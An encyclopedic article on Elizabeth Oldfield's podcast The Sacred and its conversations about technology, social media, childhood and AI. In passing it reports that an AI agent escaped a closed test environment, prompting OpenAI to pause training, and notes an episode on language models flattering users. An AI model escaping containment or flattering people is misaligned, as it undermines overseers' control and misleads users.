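# Elizabeth Oldfield's conversations about AI and technology on The Sacred podcast

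## The podcast and its question about what is sacred

*The Sacred* is a British interview podcast about people's deepest values. Since 2017 its host, Elizabeth Oldfield, has opened by asking novelists, politicians, priests, comedians and scientists what is sacred to them. Most of the conversations have little to do with technology, but a few turn to phones, social media or artificial intelligence, usually as the guest explains what they care about and how they came to care about it.

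Oldfield worked in BBC television and radio and holds a master's degree in theology from King's College London, according to her biography in Wayfare's *Spiritual Survival at the End of the World* (2025). She directed the think tank Theos from August 2011 to July 2021 and is now a senior fellow there. Her book *Fully Alive* (2024) mixes memoir with spiritual advice for unsettled times.

Theos is a Christian think tank in London that researches religion and society. It opened in 2006 with the backing of Rowan Williams, then Archbishop of Canterbury, and Cormac Murphy-O'Connor, then Catholic Archbishop of Westminster. It gets some of its core funding from the British and Foreign Bible Society but keeps its own editorial line. Chine McDonald has been director since January 2022. Theos now makes the podcast in partnership with *Comment*, a magazine of Christian thought, with money from The Jerusalem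 Trust and Open Society Foundations, according to the credits in its 2026 listing, *The Sacred*. Oldfield is also a contributing editor at *Comment*, according to The Habit's *Elizabeth Oldfield wants to be fully alive*.

The idea for the podcast came out of talks at Theos with Hussein Kesvani about a show that would not be straight theology, politics or current affairs. In *#25 things I've learnt from The Sacred Podcast*, Oldfield (2018) recalled that she had just come back from maternity leave and a long break from public debate, and wanted conversations she could not find elsewhere. On the launch page, *Introducing The Sacred podcast* (2017), Theos said guests would be asked where they had come from, what they were trying to do, and what might help heal a divided public conversation.

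### How a conversation runs

The order has changed little since. *Tea Uglow on Doubt, Life Pre–Transition, and the Shaping Power of Technology*, the transcript of Oldfield's 2023 conversation with the former Google creative director, is a good example.

1. Oldfield asks what is sacred to the guest, who has had time to think about it. She plays a private game of guessing the answer beforehand. For Uglow she had written down "curiosity", and Uglow said "ideas".
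2. She goes back to childhood and asks which big ideas were in the air at home, and whom she would have met had she met the guest as a teenager.
3. She moves to the guest's career and public arguments. If technology comes up at all, it usually comes up here.
4. Near the end she often asks for one thing the guest wishes people unlike them, or people who disagree with them, understood.
5. After the guest has gone she gives her closing reflection, a commentary on what she heard and learned.

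A September 2026 episode with James Vitali, who heads political economy at the think tank Policy Exchange, follows nearly the same order, according to its chapter marks. The sacred question comes at about two minutes, his Dorset childhood at four minutes, his politics from about ten, and Oldfield's closing reflections at 53.

Oldfield told listeners in 2023 that the world is growing more divided, and that technology encourages people to lean into the tribal, suspicious and defensive parts of themselves. She sees listening to people very different from her, rather than arguing with them, as a way to resist this, and calls it a spiritual practice. She said she includes a closing reflection because she does not want to present herself as "a neutral observer with no opinions and no perspectives". Her case for making the podcast therefore includes a judgement about technology even before any guest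 discusses it.

The method works well for showing how a guest's convictions developed. Guests who expect no rebuttal can admit to doubt or a change of mind, and the early questions give listeners something to compare the later opinions with. Oldfield is open about choosing guests by asking herself which of her own positions she has not examined, then looking for someone who might challenge them. This encourages honest listening, and it means her choice of guests reflects gaps in her own thinking more than any field of expertise.

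Oldfield's approach is much weaker at establishing whether a guest is right. Uglow, for instance, told her that people at Google had been sending up warnings about large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce language) in 2015, and in the transcript places talk of "GPT2" in that year. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Uglow may have confused events from different years, or the warnings may have been real and the name wrong. The date matters a little because Uglow's complaint was that insiders saw the trouble coming long before anyone acted. Oldfield didn't question it, and her approach more or less requires her not to.

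The closing reflection does not fix this, because Oldfield is freest to weigh a guest's claims there, when the guest can no longer reply. Listeners who want to hear two people test a claim about AI against each other will often have to do part of the testing themselves.

### What "sacred" means here

Oldfield deliberately lets guests define "sacred" for themselves. She tells Uglow to take the question in any direction, and she tells listeners it is about deep values and a person's "vision of the good". On the podcast, "sacred" means a person's deepest values, religious or not.

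"Holy" is a narrower word than "sacred", because calling a place or a book holy means claiming that it belongs to God or that God has set it apart. Guests who answer Oldfield's question are making a claim about themselves, so a psychologist of paranormal belief like Chris French, a patron of Humanists UK, can answer it without conceding anything about God. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Sacred* lists him under May 2021.

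The line between the sacred and a mere preference is harder to draw, because both are facts about the speaker. One difference is weight, since people routinely trade one preference for another without feeling that they have betrayed anything. Another is how people discover what is sacred to them. In Christ Church London's *Sacred Conversations*, Oldfield names healthy human relationships and dates the discovery to her first job. Three months into a six-month BBC contract, she shattered her leg, needed a wheelchair, could not go back to work and moved in with her parents. Uglow, too, described ideas as what was left at the lowest point of her life, when she no longer knew who she was. Both women found out what was sacred to them by losing much else, and people don't talk about their preferences that way.

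Oldfield does not hold guests to any such test, however. Their answers are self-reports from people who are used to speaking in public and know the question in advance, so a guest who names kindness may still be unkind. Her questions about childhood and career are not meant to catch anyone out, but they are a partial check, since the answers sometimes show what a guest has given up for the value they named.

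Stig Abell, a broadcaster and crime novelist who doubts that anything is sacred, came on the podcast in March 2026. The producers called the episode *I Don't Believe in the Sacred* in one place and *Is Nothing Sacred?* on Audible. Since one title is a declaration and the other a question, neither should be taken as Abell's own words. The chapter marks give a slightly better idea of what they discussed. Oldfield's question comes at 1:28, a chapter on questioning the concept of the sacred starts at 2:48, and the chapter at 6:13 is labelled "The Principles of Fairness and Kindness".

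If those labels are a fair guide, Abell balked at the word "sacred" but within five minutes was discussing the sort of thing the podcast means by it. An admirer of the format would call that a success, because the question worked on someone who had no use for religious language. A sceptic would reply that the definition is too broad to be informative. If ideas, relationships and fairness all count, no sincere answer can fail, and "everyone holds something sacred" is true by definition. The only real counterexample would be a guest who would trade anything for a good enough price, and such a guest is unlikely to admit it on a podcast.

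The definition is too loose to be much use as a theory of human beings, but it seems to work well enough as a way to start a conversation, even with a guest who objects to it. The looseness is a problem when comparing guests, because one person's "ideas" and another's "relationships" are not rival answers to a single question and can't be added up into a finding about what people hold sacred.

### The episodes that bear on technology

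The table lists the conversations that bear most clearly on technology and on what sets people apart from machines. The dates come from Theos's pages, including its list for winter 2023–24, and from My Podcast Data.

| Date | Guest | Connection with technology |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | Tea Uglow, formerly of Google | How constant connection shapes people |
| 1 November 2023 | Iain McGilchrist, psychiatrist and writer | Indirect: he writes about attention and the two halves of the brain |
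| 8 November 2023 | John Vervaeke, cognitive scientist | Indirect: he works on the mind and meaning |
| 27 March 2024 | Jonathan Haidt, social psychologist | Growing up online |
| 26 February 2025 | Jameela Jamil, actor and campaigner | Recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what each user sees next |
| March 2025 | Chine McDonald, director of Theos | Motherhood, machines and being human |
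| 21 October 2026 | Jamie Bartlett, technology writer | AI and human nature |

The American writer Michael Pollan has also talked with Oldfield about matters that bear on the difference between people and machines. That makes eight.

The eight technology episodes are a small part of the podcast. The producers had numbered 79 episodes by December 2020, and the guests they have listed or announced since bring the total to at least 120 conversations. Technology episodes therefore make up about one in fifteen, though this share is rough because both eight and 120 are minimums. The spring of 2021 was more typical, when Oldfield spoke to a rapper, a priest who writes poetry and a journalist worried about farming communities. Even Sophia Smith Galer, a guest in October 2020 who was experimenting with TikTok, was using it to report on religion.

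Episode titles also exaggerate how much of a conversation is about technology. Theos published the Jamil episode as "How Algorithms Are Breaking Society", but the two chapters with algorithms in their labels take up about five and a half of its almost 69 minutes, and another four go to short-form communication. The other chapters cover subjects such as her childhood, fame, nonviolent communication, loneliness, eating disorders, beauty standards and ageing.

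The one clear addition from the second half of 2026 is a live recording with Bartlett, which Theos released on 21 October. LSE's *How to talk to AI* (2026), the notice for a June event, describes his book *How to Talk to AI* as dealing with how people communicate with these systems and what happens when they do it badly. The producers list his own writing and thinking among the recording's subjects, along with the way language models flatter people and play on their biases. They also thank listeners who sent in their thoughts on AI before the evening. This is the only conversation in the table with AI as its declared subject throughout. The other releases from August to early November featured a rabbi, Vitali, the two founders of an arts space in Jerusalem, and the comedian Rachel Parris.

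Theos has explored the subject further than its podcast has. In July 2026 it marked its twentieth anniversary with an event on being human in the age of AI. The National Gallery's *Theos at 20* (2026) lists Rowan Williams and the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy among the speakers.

None of the guests in these listings works on an AI company's safety team. Uglow comes closest to an industry insider, but her job at Google was creative work, often with arts organisations. Bartlett reports on technology from outside. The podcast has featured people who use AI, write about it or worry about it, and much less often anyone whose job is to find out what a model will do when it goes wrong. That is a serious gap for questions about how dangerous the systems are, though it may matter little for questions of character and attention.

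The 2023 episodes are the best place to start for the guests' exact words, because Theos put full transcripts on its website that year. These include the Uglow conversation and one from June with Inaya Folarin Iman, whose episode notes link to the text. The notes for the Jamil, Vitali and Bartlett episodes have no such link, so the recordings are the safer source. The transcripts also need some care, since "lanton mind" in Uglow's is almost certainly a mistake for "lantern mind", an idea from child psychology.

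## Whether technology shapes character: the conversation with Tea Uglow

In October 2023 Oldfield looked for a guest who could talk her out of her prejudice about technology. She told listeners at the end of the episode that she had "quite strong negative feelings" about how people use it, and by her own account she was also rather addicted to social media. She had a "tech bro" in mind, someone who believed in Silicon Valley as a power for good and would say so confidently. Her guest was Tea Uglow, who had left Google that year and had lost much of her faith in it.

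Uglow joined Google in 2006 for three weeks of part-time temporary work. She stayed, and founded its Creative Lab in London and then in Sydney. The lab ran experiments with new technology. One early job was a YouTube channel for the Vatican. She remembered 21-year-olds joining because they wanted to change the world for the better, and said it had been sad to watch Google become the company its critics had predicted. By the time of the recording, she had set up Dark Swan, an AI consultancy, with other people who had left Google.

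Uglow told Oldfield that ideas are sacred to her. She seems to have meant shared ideas in particular, since she spoke of having faith in conversation and in people doubting what they think they know. That helps explain why she and Oldfield kept focusing on different aspects of technology. Uglow thinks first of the millions of people who can publish on the web, while Oldfield thinks first of how using it every day affects the user.

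### Oldfield's argument

Oldfield's key word is "formation", the gradual shaping of character by what a person does repeatedly. She built her case in two stretches, with a long answer from Uglow in between, and called her own question naive and incoherent. It is neither. Put in order, Oldfield's argument has four premises:

1. Anything people do repeatedly changes them, whether one prefers to say that it changes the soul or the brain.
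2. Liturgy, the set pattern of words and acts in worship, forms people because they repeat it. People use technology just as regularly, so it is a "social liturgy" and forms them too.
3. Companies build products around the wishes they can make money from. In Oldfield's experience these are the wishes for comfort, convenience and cheapness. Nobody earns much from her patience, her kindness, her curiosity about people unlike her, or the slow work of growing plants to feed her neighbours.
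4. Entrepreneurs start by looking for a problem, which is often only a minor inconvenience. But inconveniences may be "how we grow up as people".

If all four are true, years of ordinary use will tend to make people keener on ease and less practised in patience, even if nothing they see on a screen is false or cruel. This worry is broader than the one about children and social media, because it also applies to a contented adult ordering groceries online.

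Oldfield offered little evidence beyond her own experience. She hardly needs more to support the weak claim that repetition changes people, since anyone who has learned to type or tried to stop biting their nails knows that it does. It is much less certain that repetition changes something as general as patience, because a man can be furious with a slow web page and still be patient with his daughter.

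### Uglow's replies

Uglow began by pointing out that new technology has always alarmed people, and gave the ancient Greek complaint about writing as her example. It is a good example, although she swapped Plato and Socrates. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and grow forgetful. This is an argument about formation, so it supports Oldfield's position more than Uglow's. The king was probably right about memory, but hardly anyone now believes that the loss outweighed the gain.

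Her comparison with printing works in the same way. She said Gutenberg's press let radicals spread extreme ideas so fast that it caught the Church off guard, and a schism followed. She also described the internet as a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. These comparisons are good reasons to doubt that the changes will be bad on balance, but they don't cast doubt on whether people will change, so the premises about repetition and social liturgy still stand.

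When Oldfield raised business models, Uglow told her that "it's not actually technology that we're talking about" and that the trouble was corporations. Uglow had been happy while Google made money in order to organise the world's information, but not once it organised information in order to make money. She thus conceded nearly everything Oldfield had claimed about commercial products, but the two differ over the remedy. If corporations are the problem, a different kind of owner could build technology that helps people to be patient and kind, and Oldfield did ask whether there was "tech that could do it differently".

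Other Christian writers are less willing to excuse the technology itself. Seen & Unseen's *How tech harvests our humanity*, by a canon of Blackburn Cathedral, uses the philosopher Martin Heidegger to attack the belief that technology is neutral. Heidegger thought modern technology leads people to see everything, themselves included, as a stock of resources. If he was right, Uglow cannot separate the tool from the company so cleanly. Wikipedia has no shareholders or advertisers, yet it has changed how people look things up and what they bother to remember, so a tool can shape its users whoever owns it. Uglow is still about half right, because the owner seems to matter a great deal to the direction in which a tool changes people. Wikipedia, for example, earns nothing by keeping readers on the page once they have their answer.

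Uglow's argument is stronger when she turns to people whom the offline world had left isolated. Trans people, disabled people and mothers had all found one another online, she said, "ironically, on places like Twitter". Twitter was a commercial product, and it gave them company and a way to say who they were, which is more than comfort or cheapness. Oldfield's premise about commercial products therefore needs softening, because companies build what makes money, and that is sometimes good for people. Uglow also acknowledged that these groups had often found their enemies in the same places.

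Uglow's last reply was that users share the blame. She even called individuals "entirely responsible" for systems they complain about, because they vote for them with their feet and their money. But in the same answer she had also blamed the structure of corporations and the short terms of elected politicians, so "entirely" can't be right. A more serious problem is that if repeated use shapes people, it also shapes their later choices, so a customer whom a product has trained to be impatient isn't choosing it fully independently. Uglow herself gave the example of people who agree that nobody should use AI to write essays, then use it to write their own. She thought they did this because people look first to their own comfort and gratification, the same wishes that Oldfield thinks products feed.

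### Slowing down, and the case for inconvenience

Uglow and Oldfield discussed whether a society could decide to slow technological change. Uglow brought up China's internet firewall, stressing that she was not advocating it, and said a society that wants to control how it enters this age has to control the technology. Oldfield offered Bhutan as a "more kind of fluffy and acceptable example", a country that might notice technology changing how people relate to each other and ask for time.

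Bhutan kept out television and the internet until 1999, so delay is possible, at least for a small country with a strong government. But it requires someone with the power to refuse a technology. In Uglow's account, the early web was good because nobody had that power, and people found each other on Twitter without asking permission. Neither woman pursued this conflict, which is the hardest problem for anyone who shares Oldfield's worry and wants a government to act on it.

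Uglow never directly answered the argument from inconvenience, which is the most interesting of the four premises but also the shakiest, and which Oldfield put only as a question. A story Uglow had told earlier, for other reasons, shows why it is shaky. Her mother worked in publishing and kept meeting students who wanted to know which women writers to read and had nowhere to look them up. Eventually, in the early 1980s, with four children under six, she wrote a dictionary of women's biography. The inconvenience may well have formed Uglow's mother, but the students just went without the information. Wikipedia would spare them the trouble now, as Uglow more or less said, and it is hard to see how that would harm their character.

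So inconvenience in general does not make people grow up. A narrower and more plausible claim is that some tasks are slow because they involve another person or a skill that takes practice, and a product that speeds them up can remove the person or the practice too. That applies to growing food for the neighbours, but not to filling in the same form twice. This claim is a reason to judge products one at a time, but it doesn't support a general suspicion of technology.

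### Uglow on AI

Uglow traced the trouble with AI to the politics of the people who built the web. She said an American belief in free speech and free assembly ran through the libertarian postwar West Coast and the 1960s counterculture, and "from there come the geeks". Tim Berners-Lee, then at the physics laboratory CERN, gave away his design for the World Wide Web without patenting it. Scientists and the military lost the control that publishers and broadcasters had always kept. She saw OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a product of the same ethos.

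This works well as a history of the web but less well for AI. Berners-Lee gave his invention away, while OpenAI sells access to its best models and keeps secret how they work. Only a few companies can afford to build such models, which looks more like the return of the gatekeepers than their defeat. The comparison does capture a habit of releasing technology first and dealing with the consequences later.

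That habit was her main complaint. Uglow said OpenAI had released "really dangerous technology" and then had the gall to ask for regulation once it had established itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. She also thought Google had grown more like Facebook and OpenAI after watching Facebook disregard people's privacy and get away with it, and then watching OpenAI do much the same with AI.

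AI companies are still asking for limits on AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for labs to improve their models more slowly, and in November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's plan did not name anyone to check that labs obey.

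Uglow's objection still holds in one respect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He and Uglow are both suspicious of established firms that ask for rules, though she wanted more control over technology and he objects to its cost. Other facts fit her picture of cynical companies less well. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result of the pause.

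The early warnings from inside Google are part of the same complaint. Uglow says the company also shut down some of her work on AI, and that someone told her it was like throwing grenades at people inside the tank and asked if she would rather be outside. She dates GPT-2 to 2015, but it came out in 2019. If she was remembering 2019, the warnings still came more than three years before ChatGPT, so her complaint would be weaker but still serious.

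Despite this, Uglow described herself as fairly buoyant about AI. She said people had finally begun to face problems they should have faced years earlier, and to call out the companies responsible instead of going along with them. She thought the problems "very solvable" if individuals stopped putting their own immediate needs first. That is a lot to ask of people, and it is harder still if Oldfield is right about what everyday technology does to their appetite for comfort.

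### What Oldfield took from it

Oldfield said in her closing reflection that the plan to find an optimist "didn't work out". She had not met a tech bro, and was glad that the conversation had overturned her assumptions about technology people. She could now see the romance in the early web's promise to take information from the gatekeepers and give it to everyone, but also how hard it is to keep money and power out. She mentioned Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and open-source software, which anyone may use and change, then raised the objection that the people who write such software have to earn a living.

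This led her to ask what people would decide differently if they could return to the early days of the internet and consider how to make it "a thing that forms us in the direction that we want to be growing". Oldfield left the question open, and it is hard to answer. Berners-Lee's refusal to patent the web was generous, but it left the web as open to advertising companies as to everybody else. An owner strict enough to keep them out would have been another gatekeeper. The answer also depends on who "we" are, since Oldfield wants to grow in patience and plenty of people went online hoping for something else.

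In 2023, AI was at about the stage the web had reached in the mid-1990s, which made it the obvious place to try the experiment for real, but Oldfield did not make that connection. She put ChatGPT on her list of things to try not to worry about, and spoke of seeking the serenity to accept what she could not change. That is a sensible enough way for one person to live with bad news, but it fits awkwardly with a wish that people had made different choices about the internet while they still could.

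She returned to formation three weeks later, without mentioning AI, in *Elizabeth Oldfield on Avoiding Labels and the Need for Good Formation* (2023), her reflection on the whole series. The question that matters to her is "what kind of soul are we growing?", and she wants to be judged at her funeral by her character far more than by her achievements. Her guests that autumn had talked a lot about childhood, including the school that taught the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist to doubt how much he knew. But she also asks what adults contribute to the moral atmosphere at work and among friends, and how they let it form them.

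Oldfield then added a condition that she had not put to Uglow. Drawing on monastic tradition, she said that formation requires repetition and "intentional attention" to what a person wants to keep. She probably meant good formation, since bad habits can take hold without attention or effort, while patience and kindness have to be practised on purpose. Taken literally, the condition would undercut her case against technology, because hardly anyone scrolls through a phone with intentional attention, and so the scrolling would not form them. If she meant good formation, the two statements fit together and explain why convenience worries her so much.

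Oldfield said that in a fast information environment, listeners miss even profound remarks, especially if they play the podcast at double speed. Her modest remedy is to close with reflections meant to give the guest's words a second hearing. She finds these risky because their honesty has hurt some guests' feelings. Uglow said on social media that hearing Oldfield's reflections was her favourite part of the whole thing.

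## Attention, algorithms and growing up online

The worry that Oldfield put to Uglow covers anything people do often, including buying groceries. Other guests have focused more narrowly on the recommendation algorithm that fills a social media feed. A typical algorithm gathers posts that a user might see and predicts, from what she and similar people did before, how likely she is to click on each post, comment on it or keep watching. It multiplies each likelihood by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

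The weights can change what people see even when their tastes stay the same. If a like counts for one point and an angry face for five, a post with a 4% chance of getting an angry face scores 0.2 and ranks above a post with a 10% chance of getting a like, which scores 0.1.

Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for feeds that show people more of what they already believe. In *Eli Pariser on curiosity, the value of democracy*, he told Oldfield (2021) that Facebook had worked much like this. He said anger counted five times as much as a like, and more than love. Oldfield was startled, since "they've been telling us that that's just us". But according to the *Washington Post* report behind his remark, Facebook gave every emoji reaction, including love, five times the weight of a like from 2017. It cut the weight for anger to zero in September 2020, more than a year before the episode.

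Guests complain that algorithmic feeds take people's attention, divide them and harm the young. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence. Users can judge from their own experience whether they have wasted an evening, but not whether Instagram made a generation of girls ill.

### Attention

In *Jenny Odell on attention, where we put it, how it forms us*, the artist who wrote *How to Do Nothing* told Oldfield (2022) that the 2016 US election made her daily dealings with social media "untenable". She began sitting in a rose garden five minutes from home, and found that even that short walk let her see habits she had missed while in the middle of them.

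Odell also gave a better explanation of the harm than lost time. Drawing on a book about alienation, she distinguished what people want from what they want to want. The book's example was an addict, and Oldfield compared it to St Paul's complaint that he does not do what he wants to do. An algorithm learns mostly from clicks and viewing time, which reflect what people want but not what they want to want. If a man watches strangers argue until one in the morning and wishes he didn't, his viewing time still counts as evidence that he likes arguments.

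This complaint holds up even without proof that screens make people ill. Its weakness is that people flatter themselves. Someone who says he would rather be reading history may watch television when he has a free evening and no phone. Like Michael Pollan in his own conversation with Oldfield, Odell wants people to protect their attention, but she distrusts quitting completely. She respects anyone who deletes every app, though she suspects that a strict rule appeals to people because it is less tiring than deciding afresh each day.

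### Division

Oldfield told Odell that when she asks people what is driving them apart, they often mention social media. Odell did not "necessarily fully blame it". She said that city and country people in California had come to identify more strongly with their own side, and that this fed into social media, which then added to the division. If she is right, better social media feeds would slow the division but not end it.

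The February 2025 episode with Jameela Jamil includes an experiment in swapping feeds that lasts about four minutes, according to the chapter marks in Theos' *Jameela Jamil* (2025). The marks do not show who swapped with whom or what Jamil concluded.

A swap like this can show two people that the same war or election looks quite different on someone else's phone. But they can't conclude from it that the feeds made their views diverge, because each feed partly reflects what its owner clicked on before. Researchers have to assign feeds at random to separate cause from effect.

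Researchers working with Meta tested limits on algorithmic recommendations around the 2020 US election. Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 7/31* described their results as complicated and disputed, but reported that the limits made no significant difference to partisanship or political knowledge. In *What's Influencing Politics Online?* (March 2026), DiResta, Lubin and colleagues spoke to Philine Widmer, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper about a newer experiment on X. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several issues over seven weeks, while switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. That makes the Meta result less reassuring, since turning an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects.

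However, neither change on X significantly altered how much people disliked the other party, which is mostly what Oldfield means by division. Feeds may do more to distort what people believe about their opponents than to increase dislike. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* describes an experiment in which people whose feed favoured engaging posts overestimated the animosity between parties. That is a milder harm than hatred, but it matters to a podcast that asks people to listen to each other, because few will try if they expect contempt.

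Pariser wanted more options than an algorithm or no algorithm, and researchers have started to build other kinds of algorithm. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford describes a trial of alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. They included a feed that promotes posts with support from both parties and one that replaces political content with posts that break stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

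### Jonathan Haidt on childhood

Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, told Oldfield (2024), in *Jonathan Haidt on Religion, Psychedelics and the Anxious Generation*, that truth is sacred to him, but admitted to a lapse. As a young researcher who badly needed a job, he interviewed people in a Philadelphia park to learn whether disgust changes moral judgement. He saw a hint of the effect he wanted, but it was not statistically significant. One outlier was a man who had been smoking pot during the interview. Haidt cut two outliers and felt uneasy. He collected more data, the effect vanished, and he dropped the work. The story is relevant because his critics now argue with him about which data count.

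Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation*, published that month, that adults overprotect children in the physical world and underprotect them online. Until about 1990, he said, children had a "play based childhood". Then American, British and Canadian parents began to fear abduction and abuse and kept their children indoors, just as computers and video games gave children a reason to stay there. Few children had an iPhone in 2010 and most did by 2015. Around 2013, mental health declined sharply across the English-speaking countries, especially among girls. Haidt called the phone an "experience blocker" because most children, by his figures, spend nine or ten hours a day on it that would otherwise go to friends, hobbies, books and bicycles.

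Haidt told Oldfield that mental health stayed pretty stable from 1990 to 2010, so by his own dates, twenty years of disappearing play did little visible damage. The loss of play may have left children less able to cope with what came next, but the theory has to attribute most of the harm to phones.

Haidt thinks families are stuck in a collective action problem, in which each parent gives in because the others have. He proposed four norms to get them out:

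1. No smartphone before high school, at about 14.
2. No social media until 16.
3. Schools that lock phones away for the whole day.
4. Far more free play and independence.

He thought these could take rates of mental illness about halfway back to their 2012 level.

Haidt, an atheist who belongs to a synagogue, talked a lot about religion in the conversation. The biologist David Sloan Wilson persuaded him that religious groups are more cohesive and trusting, and conservative writers persuaded him that people need family, tradition and constraint. Haidt did not connect religion with phones, though the connection is easy to make, since a congregation can keep a rule about phones that one household can't, and his book has a chapter on the spiritual effects of phone-based life.

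Oldfield has many male academic friends who think religion is good for society but cannot believe in God, and she pressed him on what held him back. He attributed it to a systematising mind and a boring religious childhood, and added that LSD had given him something like a religious experience at 29.

Oldfield did not press Haidt on phones. She called the book "extremely sobering and illuminating", and said afterwards that it and the work of the Christian writer Andy Crouch had probably convinced her to hold the line on phones in her own family. A couple of years earlier she had tried to form a group of parents who would do this together, but almost no one was interested, and some felt judged. Her story supports Haidt's account of the trap parents are in, whether or not he is right about mental illness.

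### The dispute over the cause

Haidt told Oldfield that nobody had even offered a rival theory. Two days after the episode, Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, offered several in a *Nature* review of his book, including economic hardship after the 2008 crash, violence and the opioid epidemic. She objected mainly to his reading of the research. She wrote that hundreds of studies had looked for large effects and had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. Where a link did appear over time, she added, it often ran the other way, with young people who were already unhappy using social media more.

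Andrew Przybylski has long made a similar case. In 2019 he and Amy Orben calculated that digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. The Oxford Internet Institute (2024) featured him on its podcast with Sakshi Ghai. She studies adolescents in sub-Saharan Africa and South and Southeast Asia, and we can learn very little about those regions from Haidt's graphs of English-speaking countries.

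Haidt replied to Odgers on his Substack, *After Babel*. He cited experiments as well as correlations, and argued that the crash can't explain a decline that appeared in several countries at once and continued while the American economy recovered. He has also objected that averaging across all screen use and both sexes hides a stronger link between social media and depression in girls. He thinks studies of individuals miss harm to groups, because a girl who quits Instagram alone still has friends on it. That last reply is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to refute.

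He had also given Oldfield a rival theory earlier in the conversation, when he said that ideas about victimhood and oppression, which swept through universities between 2012 and 2015, were "psychologically devastating" to students. Those are nearly the same years, so if the ideas did such damage, the phone was not the only harmful change.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children and found that when a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to rise the year after, while symptoms did not predict later use. This is evidence against Odgers's view of the direction of the link. But University of Manchester researchers followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and reported in January 2026 that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid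 adults to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and found tiny improvements in their emotional state, of 0.06 and 0.04 of a standard deviation respectively.

Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) partly tested Haidt's third norm by comparing 30 English schools. They found that pupils' wellbeing was no better at schools with strict phone rules, but pupils at those schools didn't spend much less time on their phones overall. Since December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, which should test Haidt's argument about groups better than any study of individuals can.

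On this evidence, social media probably does some harm to some young people, but Haidt was much too sure that it explains the whole decline. A parent or head teacher doesn't need the larger claim to support phone-free lessons, which are worth having even if they don't cure anyone's depression.

Haidt had already extended his worry to AI ten months before he appeared on the podcast. In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would make social media much more addictive for children.

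### Freya India on girls

Freya India, a member of Generation Z, writes about girlhood. She spoke with Oldfield in January 2025 in *Why is Gen Z Having an Identity Crisis?* (Oldfield, 2025). The producers' summary lists social media among the topics they discussed, along with individualism, left-wing ideas, changes in parenting, family breakdown and the way people now talk about mental health. It doesn't specify how much India blames each one, but it suggests that her explanation includes more causes than Haidt's.

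India's support for Haidt is not independent, since Mounk introduces her as a staff writer for Haidt's newsletter, *After Babel*. Mounk writes in his summary of his conversation with India that the problems people blame on social media addiction often stem from a broader desire for wisdom and meaning. If so, taking the phone away would remove a poor substitute without satisfying that desire. Haidt's fourth norm at least offers something to replace the phone.

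*Girls in an Online World* (Italia, 2026) describes India's book *Girls* as an account of an unsettling and emotionally numbing way to grow up. A writer who grew up that way can describe it better than a survey can, but she can't compare herself with the woman she would have been otherwise, which is the comparison Haidt and Odgers disagree about.

### Oldfield's own habits

Oldfield was due to look back over all eight guests of the series a week after the Haidt episode, and Theos titled the result *Elizabeth Oldfield on Values, Vulnerability, and the Limitations of Social Media*. By then she had been talking for years about the pull of social media on her. In her 2018 *Express* article, *It is time to ditch Facebook and embrace life, says Elizabeth Oldfield*, she recalled joining Facebook as a student and loving it for the shared memories, the events and the chance to "stalk exes", until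 she noticed that it was changing how she thought. After talking to Odell in 2022, she said she spent a great deal of time in digital space, thinking about huge global problems instead of the people in front of her, and doubted that this was any good for her.

Oldfield's work makes it hard for her to leave social media. In March 2024, with a book coming out, she said she was scared that short, "tweetable" versions of an argument can badly distort a writer's work, as she thought they had Haidt's. A few minutes later she told listeners that sharing quotes from the transcripts on social media was a great way to bring people to the podcast.

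## What guests say separates people from machines

When a guest tells Oldfield what makes people special, the guest may be predicting what engineers will fail to build or saying what is worth loving in a person. A quality can be a reason to value people even if machines have it too. Computers have been beating the best human chess players since the late 1990s, but crowds still follow human tournaments and mostly ignore the far better games that computers play against each other.

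### Feeling and the body

Michael Pollan came on the podcast in May 2026, a few months after publishing *A World Appears*, his book about consciousness. He told KQED that he defines consciousness as subjective experience, or awareness. He also draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. By that definition, a bat is presumably conscious and a toaster is not.

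Pollan explained his doubts about conscious machines in a radio interview that February, Michigan Public's *Michael Pollan says AI may 'think' — but it will never be conscious* (2026). He follows the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Mark Solms, who think consciousness began with feelings rather than thought. Brains exist to keep bodies alive, and the body signals its needs to the brain through hunger, pain and fear. A computer can solve problems without any of this, so it may think and still feel nothing. Pollan adds that language models learn from what people put on the internet, and miss what people learn from contact with nature and each other.

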